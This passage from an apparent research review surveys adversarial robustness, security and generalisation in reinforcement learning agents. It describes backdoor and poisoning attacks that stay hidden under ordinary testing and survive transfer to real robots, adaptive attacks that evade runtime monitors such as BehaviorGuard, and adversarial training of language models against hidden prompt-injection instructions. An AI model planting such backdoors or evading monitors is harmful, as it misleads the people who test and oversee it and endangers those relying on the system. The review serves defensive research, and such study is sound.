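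The Go adversaries were of this last kind and used no gradients from KataGo's network, but a trained attacker can also fail because its training went badly. During the nine rounds, three of the adversaries did poorly against their victims, which made those victims look robust. The last adversary later beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three had got stuck during training. Lee and colleagues found that attackers with access only to the robot's actions steered it to 11.1 wrong goals per episode, while attackers that also had access to its sensor readings steered it to 6.2. Extra information cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the better-informed attackers must have learned badly.

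A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attacker's skill. The limits that Li and colleagues calculated for their Atari agents cover attacks nobody has yet designed, but only those that change each pixel by no more than one shade. In Go, the attacker makes legal moves over a whole game, and a small perturbation set cannot describe them.

### Language models trained against an attacker

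Developers now use similar contests to protect language models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model against an attacker that disguises harmful requests. In tests with adaptive attacks, this training cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent, but that of GCG, which searches for effective strings of text, only from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. The defence focused on readable prompts, so it protected best against attacks like those in its training. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker against a varied group of models and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. These attacks hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as emails or web pages. When the hidden text imitated the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per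 cent of attacks and the earlier GPT-5.1 only 5.2 per cent. In unfamiliar scenarios, where GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, it succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence of generalisation over attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The adversaries that defeated the defended versions of KataGo had trained against the finished program, which is a harder test. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for performance on ordinary tasks or for refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear how much usefulness, if any, the model lost in becoming more secure.

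## Whether an agent can perform well in new conditions and still be insecure

KataGo's skill did not make it secure, and research on attacks that transfer between agents and on poisoned training gives reason to doubt that generalising well makes an agent harder to exploit. One might expect it to, because an agent that copes with unfamiliar levels, or with a real robot after training in a simulator, has presumably learned something dependable about its task.

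### Attacks that work on agents the attacker has never seen

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether agents trained on different Atari games share weaknesses. If they didn't, an attacker would need access to the particular agent, or a good copy of it. Korkmaz looked for high-sensitivity directions, along which a small change to the picture greatly lowers the agent's return, while a random change of the same size does almost nothing.

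A simple policy shows why such directions exist. Suppose the agent scores each action $a$ by multiplying every pixel by a weight and summing, $\langle w_a,s\rangle$, and takes the action with the highest score. If action $b$ is often harmful, an attacker can add a little of the pattern $w_b$ to every picture. A change of length $\kappa$ in that direction raises the score of $b$ by $\kappa\|w_b\|$. A random change of the same length typically moves the score by only $\kappa\|w_b\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For a picture of 84 by 84 pixels, the random change has an effect 84 times smaller.

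Korkmaz computed a direction $v$ from one randomly chosen screen and added the same change to every screen $s'$ of a different episode:

$$s^*=s'+\kappa\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

The second episode came from the same game or another one. Korkmaz found the directions with two standard search methods, Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net. Elastic-net tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The table gives the impact on vanilla agents, averaged over ten episodes, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total collapse).

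| Game under attack | Random noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
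| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Directions found in another game with the elastic-net search did far more harm than noise in all six games, but those found with the Carlini–Wagner search did no more harm than noise in three of the six. In CrazyClimber, a Carlini–Wagner direction from the game itself ruined the agent's performance, while one from another game barely affected it. Agents therefore share some sensitive directions but not all.

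Part of the damage comes from repeating the same change. In JamesBond, computing a new elastic-net change for every screen had an impact of 0.10, compared with 0.61 for one fixed change. The new changes pushed the agent towards different actions, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, so it did not jump far enough to clear obstacles.

Korkmaz also added directions from vanilla agents to the observations of agents with the SA-DDQN defence. Directions from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Directions from a different game had an impact of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 respectively. The defence had not removed these weaknesses, although the test may have gone beyond what SA-DDQN is designed to resist. SA-DDQN is designed for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while Korkmaz limited the total length of the change, which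 allows larger changes to a few pixels.

### Fragile features or similar networks

Korkmaz suggests that the agents learn "non-robust features", an idea from research on image classifiers. Such features are patterns that help a network do its task but can be disturbed by a tiny change to the input. If the features that let an agent generalise were also fragile, better generalisation would bring a weakness that an attacker could exploit without seeing the target agent.

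The experiments do not establish this, because Korkmaz did not measure how the agents performed in new conditions or whether they would play worse without the fragile features. The agents were also very similar, since they all learned with versions of the same Q-learning algorithm from images produced by the same software. Korkmaz did compare four variants of the network, but only on Pong, where the impact was at least 0.97 for every variant, which left little room for differences between them.

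Similar networks that fail in similar ways would produce the same results. The same action number can stand for different moves in different games, so a pattern that means "go left" in RoadRunner may mean nothing in Pong. General visual features, such as edges, could still be useful in both. A direct test would be to train a new agent on pictures in which only the fragile features indicate the right action, and then measure how well it plays the ordinary game. If it played well, the features would be both useful and fragile.

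Whatever the cause, an attacker who can alter an agent's observations may be able to develop the attack using a different agent, even one that plays another game. The target agent's high returns in its own game did not indicate this vulnerability.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An attacker who can influence training has another option. A backdoored policy behaves like two policies in one:

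$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{normal}}(s)&\text{if the trigger is absent}\\ \pi_{\text{attacker}}(s)&\text{if the trigger is present}\end{cases}$$

In environments where the trigger never appears, this policy gets the same return as $\pi_{\text{normal}}$, so its average return over new environments and its generalisation gap are also the same. Testing in more varied conditions helps only if one of them contains the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one episode in a million, a designer who runs 10,000 test episodes has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it.

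Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, first demonstrated a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning. They tampered with a tiny share of the agent's training experience so that it learned to link a small patch in the corner of the screen with an action the attacker chose. In Breakout without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted between 621 and 741 frames on average before losing a life, compared with 613 for a clean agent. With the patch on the screen, the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 frames, while the clean agent was unaffected.

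Early backdoor attacks did not always stay hidden. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that, on some tasks, fixed changes to the reward must either fail to plant the backdoor or spoil the agent's normal behaviour. When they tried a version of TrojDRL on a car-racing task, the agent kept only 27 per cent of its normal return, a loss that ordinary testing would reveal.

Their own attack adapts its changes to the task. They prove that a policy is optimal in the tampered task if and only if it always takes the attacker's action when it sees the trigger and is optimal in the original task the rest of the time. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally. If that holds, learning the backdoor doesn't reduce the agent's performance in the original task, so a tester has no drop to detect. A better learning algorithm will also learn the backdoor more reliably.

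Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, obtained similar guarantees for an attacker with much less access. In their attack, called Daze, the attacker supplies the simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards. The simulated world responds so that the agent does worse if it ignores the trigger.

| Attack | Tasks | Share of training poisoned | Attacker's action taken on trigger | Return without trigger |
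|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Atari games | 0.025% | 99–100% | Close to a clean agent's |
| SleeperNets | Six, including driving and trading | 0.0006% at the lowest | 100% | At least 96.5% of a clean agent's |
| Daze | Three simulated robots | 1% | 92–99% | At least 94% of a clean agent's |
| Daze | Four Atari games | 0.3% | 98–100% | At least 94% of a clean agent's |

These figures come from experiments in which the researchers controlled both the attacker and the agent, so they show what an attacker with the stated access could do but not how often such attacks happen.

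### Backdoors that survive a move to new conditions

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an agent can perform well in new conditions and still be insecure. They moved policies containing backdoors from a simulator to real robots, which is one of the hardest common tests of generalisation, and both the normal behaviour and the backdoors carried over. One policy controlled a small wheeled robot trained to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. In the real world it crossed safely when the backdoor's trigger was absent, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. A second robot normally delivered a ball to a table, but turned sharply and dropped the ball when the trigger was present.

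A backdoor can also generalise badly. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested several backdoor attacks on a physical robot. TrojDRL succeeded 34.5 per cent of the time and the later BadRL 57.0 per cent, partly because the trigger does not always look the same through a real camera. A new attack designed for these conditions did better, and the robot with this backdoor still reached the goal in 89.1 per cent of runs without the trigger.

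Rathbun, Lin and colleagues point out that changes made by a malicious simulator could go unnoticed among the variations that domain randomisation introduces to help agents generalise. In the Atari game Frogger, their backdoored agents scored 480 on average and clean agents 380. They suggest that the tampering may have worked like training for robustness, although scores varied enough between runs for chance to explain much of the difference. An unusually high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent's training was free of tampering.

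The trigger can look normal. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, used a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, a normal sight in that world. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the cross, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it. An ordinary test could include such a trigger by chance, but *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) considers triggers that look normal yet depend on conditions that almost never occur naturally.

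An attacker can also add a backdoor after training by changing some of the finished network's weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes such backdoors and gives an upper limit on how much this can reduce the agent's normal return. Agents that learn by copying recorded behaviour are vulnerable too. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), altering 2.31 per cent of the recordings gave the trigger almost complete control over one action, while performance without the trigger stayed close to normal.

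### When better learning also helps the attacker

Agents can lose their ability to learn as training goes on, and designers use several methods to preserve it. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, examined how seven of these methods affect backdoors, in 14,664 cases. All but sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made backdoors less effective. SAM steers training towards flatness, which Li, Lv and colleagues used as a stand-in for generalisation.

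On simulated robots, when the attacker planted the backdoor in an already trained agent, SAM raised the attack's success rate from 18 to 33 per cent and the score for normal performance from 0.745 to 0.814. Combining several methods raised both further, to 42 per cent and 0.915. By contrast, limiting the size of the network's weights reduced attack success by 17 per cent on average over all tasks and normal performance by 20 per cent.

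Ma and colleagues attribute the effect of SAM to the flat solutions it finds, in which a backdoor survives later changes to the weights. In these tests, SAM made learning more stable for the attacker's task as well as the designer's. The effect depends on when the attack happens, since SAM hardly changed the success rate when the attacker was active from the start of training. The study measured performance on the original tasks, not in new environments, so the link to generalisation is indirect.

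### Defences against backdoors

Methods for finding backdoors in image classifiers work poorly on deep reinforcement learning agents. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network, hoping to separate out the poisoned ones. It failed to do so with 20,000 poisoned examples among 80 million. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that forces one particular output, recovered the trigger in Breakout. It failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random, because the trigger did not force any single output.

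Later defences suit reinforcement learning better. SHINE and BIRD try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, instead watch the agent's behaviour while it runs. At each step they compare the probability $p_k$ of each action with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

$$\text{drift}=\frac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2$$

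If an action usually has a probability of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a jump to 0.6 adds 8 to the drift. When the drift stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing the agent's action half of the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs.

In Breakout, the trigger cut the average score from 445 to 33. BIRD restored it to 404, BehaviorGuard to 518 and SHINE to 571. The ranking changed under an attack that kept the tampered rewards within normal limits. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, SHINE fell from 1.07 under standard attacks to 0.72 under this one, while BehaviorGuard rose from 1.05 to 1.09. Defences against backdoors can therefore also generalise poorly to new attacks.

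The five-step rule prevents many false alarms, because the threshold is set so that one clean step in twenty exceeds it. The rule also lets the first four harmful actions through. That may not matter in Breakout, where Kiourti and colleagues' agents took at least 20 frames on average to lose a life, but a car can crash sooner.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, judge each step separately. They fit a statistical model to clean runs and flag steps about which the model is very uncertain. Over seven games, a randomly chosen backdoored step received a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 86 per cent of the time. This is useful but far from sufficient when triggers are rare. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, even a detector that caught every triggered step and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of clean steps would raise about 50 false alarms for each real one.

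Both systems treat unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious, which conflicts with generalisation, because a healthy agent should act differently on an icy road than it did on dry roads. Guo and Huang prove that the model's uncertainty about harmless steps vanishes as clean data accumulate, but only for steps from the same distribution as those data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need recalibration when conditions change. The more varied the conditions an agent has to handle, the harder it is to tell a backdoor from a sensible response to something new.

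Adaptive attackers are a further difficulty. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately keep the drift small to future work. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which presents a defence for competitive games, acknowledges that the defence is sensitive to adaptive attacks but argues that such attacks would also be weaker and easier to notice. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues say that defences based on clean data cannot help if the only simulator is the malicious one. For now they recommend simulators whose code the designer can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss problems.

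### Copied policies and private training data

A policy can also be worth stealing. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied policies by imitation and used the copies to attack the originals. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and Zhang (2020) first inferred which family of algorithms had trained the agent, then imitated it with an algorithm from that family. Their copies made adversarial attacks much more successful. Watermarks, which are hidden marks of ownership in a network, did not stop the theft.

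Robust training could raise or lower this risk. A policy that responds similarly to similar inputs may be easier to copy, because each observed action reveals what the agent would do in many nearby situations. But a copy of a robust agent might be less useful for preparing attacks if small changes to the input no longer fool the original. The demonstrations of copying do not show which effect is stronger.

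An attacker may also want to know what an agent trained on, such as whether a particular patient's records were in the data. Better generalisation could make this harder to find out, because a large generalisation gap reveals something about which levels an agent has seen. The RADIAL defence narrowed this gap in all three of the Procgen games, which would give an attacker less information, but average returns don't measure how much an attacker could learn from individual actions. Wu and colleagues describe research on the security of reinforcement learning as comparatively limited, and none of the evidence here supports a firm conclusion about whether robust training protects private data.

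### The parts of security that returns cannot measure

Resistance to altered observations is the part of security closest to robustness, and in principle it includes resistance to triggers. If the perturbation set contained the trigger, the backdoored policy's robust return would fall sharply. But the designer does not know the trigger. The patch that Kiourti and colleagues used changes nine pixels by many shades, so a proof that the agent's action stays the same when each pixel changes by at most one shade would not cover it. A set large enough to include every possible patch might also include changes that hide what the agent needs to see.

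An agent could pass every test of robustness and generalisation after an attacker had compromised both the integrity of its training and its confidentiality. Integrity concerns who could alter the simulator, the rewards, the data or the finished weights, and this can differ completely between two policies with identical returns in every test. Confidentiality can also be lost without affecting performance, because copying a policy or learning about its training data need not change how the agent behaves. A designer can therefore protect integrity and confidentiality only by controlling and recording who has access.

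## Training methods that aim at robustness and generalisation together

Access control protects training, but a deployed policy still has to cope with altered inputs and new conditions. Several recent training methods try to prepare it for both. Each addresses one reason robustness and generalisation seem to conflict, such as an adversary so strong that the agent learns nothing, and changes training to remove that problem. Some designers measured only robustness and others only generalisation, and hardly any tested their method against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

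### An adversary that is too strong

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the strength of the attack used in training should vary from state to state. They use an example similar to that of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge to reach a reward. On the open ground before the bridge, an attacker could hide nearly everything the robot sees and the robot could still recover. On the bridge, the same attack would make it fall every time, however long it trained, so it would never receive the reward and could not learn how to reach it. An attack weak enough to let the robot cross would teach it little on open ground.

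Let $Q_0$ be the best achievable return from a given state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return under the strongest allowed attack. Their rule permits an attack only if an agent that had adapted to it could still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_0-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

If these two returns are 100 and 20, $\alpha=0.6$ permits only attacks under which the agent can still achieve a return of 68. The adversary has its full strength at $\alpha=0$ and cannot reduce the best achievable return at $\alpha=1$. BARPO instead weakens the adversary by giving it a different objective.

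The value of $\alpha$ also sets how much natural return the agent should give up for safety. To a good approximation, it should switch to a safer option when the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss of natural return. With $\alpha=0.6$ this factor is 1.5. Suppose crossing the bridge returns 100 without an attack and 0 in the worst case, and a detour returns 90 without an attack. The detour is better if its worst-case return is above 15. But if the strongest attack destroys all reward on every route, no detour has a better worst case, and the agent learns to recover from disturbances but not to avoid dangerous places.

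In a deep network the best achievable returns are unknown, so Schott, Gherbi and colleagues estimate them during training:

1. Keep a slowly updated copy of the agent as a reference.
2. Train another network to predict the reference agent's return after an attack of any given size.
3. At each step, compare 40 possible sizes and find the largest one that keeps the predicted return above the limit.
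4. Draw the actual size at random, mostly below that value, and apply a standard gradient attack of that size to the observation.

They tested the method on the simulated half-cheetah, starting from an agent that could already run. Agents that trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes protected agents more broadly, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ had a higher return both without an attack and at every attack strength.

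These tests measured natural return and robustness to altered observations on one robot with three random starts per setting. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues suggest that the method could improve generalisation, but they did not test the agents in new environments. They also used the same kind of attack in the main test as in training, and did not train an attacker against the finished agent.

### Worst cases that make an agent timid

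Training an agent for extremely bad dynamics may make it too cautious to do its task well. Domain randomisation has a different weakness, because it gives easy versions of the environment as much weight as those in which the agent fails. Kim and Sreenath (2026) propose a compromise between these approaches, called RAPO, in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*.

One part of RAPO limits how far the adversary can change the chances of each next state. If $\hat p$ stands for the simulator's dynamics, the adversary may choose any dynamics $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat p$ is at most $\epsilon$. A standard result turns the search over all such dynamics into a search for one number, $\eta$:

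$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]\;=\;\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}$$

The worst dynamics multiply the chance of each next state by a factor proportional to $e^{-\eta V}$, so low-value states become more likely. For example, suppose two next states, with values 1 and 0, are equally likely. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the adversary can raise the chance of the low-value state to about 72 per cent, which lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0.28. It could make that state certain only if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.69. Solving for $\eta$ at every step would take too long, so Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict it.

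The other part of RAPO uses a set of simulators with different physical settings. It scores each simulator $k$ by the average value $h_k$ of the states that the current policy reaches there, and gives it the weight

$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_j\rho_j\,e^{-\beta h_j}}$$

where $\rho_k$ is its original weight. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary domain randomisation, and with a very large $\beta$ only the worst simulator counts. If three simulators have equal original weights and scores of 10, 9 and 6, then $\beta=0.5$ gives them weights of 10, 16 and 74 per cent. A second divergence limit determines $\beta$ and stops the weights from moving too far from the original ones.

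Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. In the unfamiliar test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 metre long and the random disturbances were twice as large. EPOpt, one of the methods in the table, trains the agent on the simulated conditions in which it does worst.

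| Method | Error in familiar conditions (cm) | Error in unfamiliar conditions (cm) | Crashes in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO had by far the lowest error in unfamiliar conditions, and its error in familiar ones was only 0.1 cm higher than PPO's. The errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the other methods look better than they were. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12 or 16 per cent, so the rates may be averages over several agents. If RAPO flew only 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be more than 10 per cent even though it had zero crashes.

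Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO and PPO on a simulated two-legged walker, varying mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from half to one and a half times their normal values. Training had covered only changes of up to 20 per cent. RAPO did about as well as PPO within the training range and much better outside it. Removing either part of RAPO lowered the return outside that range, and removing both lowered it most. The experiments measured generalisation to new dynamics and robustness to random disturbances, but did not include an attacker. RAPO's model of uncertainty also does not cover false sensor readings.

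### Differences the agent should ignore

An agent that learns from images may rely on details that have nothing to do with its task, such as the background of a game. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an adversary to discourage this. Two agents learn the same game. Each has an encoder $\psi$, which turns the screen into a list of numbers, and a policy $\pi$, which chooses an action from that list. The first agent passes each screen $s$ through both encoders and adds this term to the loss that its training minimises:

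$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\psi_1(s))\,\|\,\pi_1(\psi_2(s))\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_2(\psi_2(s))\,\|\,\pi_2(\psi_1(s))\big)$$

Xie and Zhang reward each of two agents for acting the same way whichever encoder it uses, and for making the other agent's actions differ depending on the encoder. They expect both agents to stop relying on details that only one encoder picks up.

They trained the agents on 500 levels of each of eight Procgen games at the hard setting and tested them on the full range of levels. The two agents averaged 5.45 and 5.51, compared with 2.87 for PPO. Much of the difference comes from BigFish and Fruitbot. Without those two games, the first agent averaged 4.61 and PPO averaged 3.57. PPO did better in CaveFlyer.

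The scores are averages over all of training, so fast learning raises them as well as good final play. Xie and Zhang report that the method also improved performance on the training levels, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant details. They measured generalisation but did not attack the agents. Their result still shows that training with an adversary can go together with better play on new levels, at least when the adversary disturbs the agent's internal description of the screen rather than the pixels.

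Their theory gives less support. They prove that the return over all levels is at least the training return minus $\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $M$ is the chance that a randomly drawn level is one of the training levels. With 500 training levels out of an enormous number, $M$ is close to zero, so the subtracted amount is almost as large as the whole range of possible returns and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

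### Differences the agent should adapt to

An agent should behave the same way against a new background, but it should adjust to a heavier load. A policy has to compromise between light and heavy loads if it treats them alike, but not if it can work out which one it is carrying. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* why this applies to generalisation more broadly.

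Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can either look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map. It learns to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of maps correctly in new zoos, looking through the windows is better there, even though it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

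Many environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training. Ghosh and colleagues treat the true one as hidden information. If $D$ is the training experience and $p(M\mid D)$ the probability that the true environment is $M$, the expected return in testing is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,M)\big]$$

The agent may see the whole state and still not know how its environment will respond. It gets evidence about this during an episode, so the best policy usually needs memory. The best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random, as in Grand-Clément's two-action problem.

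Ghosh and colleagues show this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label, losing a point for each wrong guess until it is right. Suppose it gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it remembers its wrong guesses, it can try the labels in that order and make 0.5 wrong guesses on average. The best policy without memory guesses at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of these probabilities, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses. An agent that always picks the most likely label is right on its first guess 60 per cent of the time and otherwise repeats the same wrong guess until the episode ends. An ordinary Q-learning agent behaved this way.

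The right amount of randomness in a policy depends on how unsure the agent is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy learning, which encourages randomness regardless of that uncertainty, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of the four makes likely. On new Procgen levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in three games and matched it in a fourth, but these tests measured only generalisation.

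### GRAM

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines adaptation with worst-case training for a four-legged robot. In the simulator, the designer knows the friction, the load and the strength of each motor. One network compresses these values into eight numbers, $z$, which the policy uses to control the robot's movements. These values are unavailable on the real robot, so an adaptation network estimates $z$ from the last 16 steps (about a third of a second) of sensor readings and commands.

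The estimate is reliable only in conditions like those in training. GRAM therefore makes eight estimates at each step, using different random inputs, and measures how much they disagree. If $\mu_t$ is their average and $\sigma_t^2$ their total variance, the policy receives

$$z_t=\lambda_t\,\mu_t+(1-\lambda_t)\,z_{\text{rob}},\qquad \lambda_t=e^{-k\max(0,\;\sigma_t^2-\delta)}$$

Here $z_{\text{rob}}$ is a fixed signal for cautious behaviour. The robot adapts when the estimates agree and $\lambda_t$ is 1, but behaves cautiously when they disagree strongly and $\lambda_t$ approaches 0. Queeney and colleagues choose $\delta$ and $k$ so that about one familiar step in ten causes some shift towards caution.

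The policy learns both kinds of behaviour together. In some of the parallel simulations, it receives the true $z$ and trains normally. In the others, it receives $z_{\text{rob}}$ while an adversary learns to push the robot off course. The simulations swap settings between rounds, so a single episode can include both settings.

All training took place on flat, solid ground with at most 3 kg of extra weight. The table shows how well the robot kept to the commanded speed in simulation, scored from 0 to 1. Moderate changes included 6 kg of extra weight and a 5-degree slope, and large changes included 9 kg and a 10-degree slope.

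| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptation without an adversary | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM without the switch to caution | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Two separate policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM came close to the best method in every column. Most of its advantage over plain adaptation came from training one policy on both kinds of data, since GRAM without the switch to caution still scored 0.55 under large changes. Switching between two separately trained policies did not help.

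Queeney and colleagues then tested the policies on a real robot. In four moderately difficult settings, every method reached a goal 6 metres away in every trial. GRAM was fastest, averaging 8.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for adversarial training and 9.4 for adaptation alone. In three harder settings (a 9 kg load, a slippery surface and a ramp onto foam), GRAM succeeded in 15 of 15 trials, adversarial training in 12 and adaptation alone in 2. The adversarially trained robot sometimes got stuck because it had learned a wide, cautious gait. Chance could explain GRAM's lead over adversarial training in these harder settings, but not its lead over adaptation alone.

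These experiments measured generalisation to unfamiliar dynamics, including surface changes partway through a trial. The only attacker was the one that pushed the robot during training.

### Whether an attacker could mislead the part that adapts

GRAM sets its level of caution from its sensor readings, so an attacker who can alter them might exploit this. Making familiar ground look unfamiliar would make the robot more cautious, but the adversarially trained robot's score of 0.87 in familiar conditions suggests that this would do little harm. The attacker could also keep the robot from becoming cautious by making unfamiliar ground look familiar. The score of 0.55 without the switch suggests that this alone would do limited harm too. An attacker who could manipulate the estimate itself, for example by making a heavy load look light, might do much more harm. Queeney and colleagues did not test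 such attacks.

Attacks on other adaptive systems show that the risk is real. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied agents that learn a new task from a few samples. An attacker who tampered with the rewards in those samples could easily make the agents perform much worse. GRAM doesn't use rewards to adapt, so this attack would not work on it directly. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) attacked models that keep adjusting themselves after deployment. The attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of inputs that carried a trigger, while the overall statistics of the models' predictions stayed close to normal.

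A direct test of GRAM would be to train an attacker to alter the trained robot's sensor readings, and to reward the attacker for making the robot fall while the eight estimates still agree.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

An agent can keep all its skill in a new environment but use it to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of training levels can prevent it.

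Ordinary training maximises the average return. If the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may well leave this behaviour uncorrected. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the same mouse fails most of the time.

The remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

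$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return in it. An adversary that looked for low returns could choose mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese at all, and these teach nothing. Such mazes have no regret, because no policy does better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see which level it is in, and training brings its highest regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any mix of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

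They compared domain randomisation with two methods that approximate this adversary. PLR stores levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels. In two of three grid worlds, domain randomisation learned the right goal only when about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, both regret-based methods needed only 1 per cent or less of levels to do so. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

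In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so the designer must estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has had in that level. This estimate worked badly in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Levels with many keys and few chests would have revealed the wrong goal, but the agent rarely did well in them by chance, so its estimated regret was small. ACCEL therefore passed over these levels and did worse than domain randomisation.

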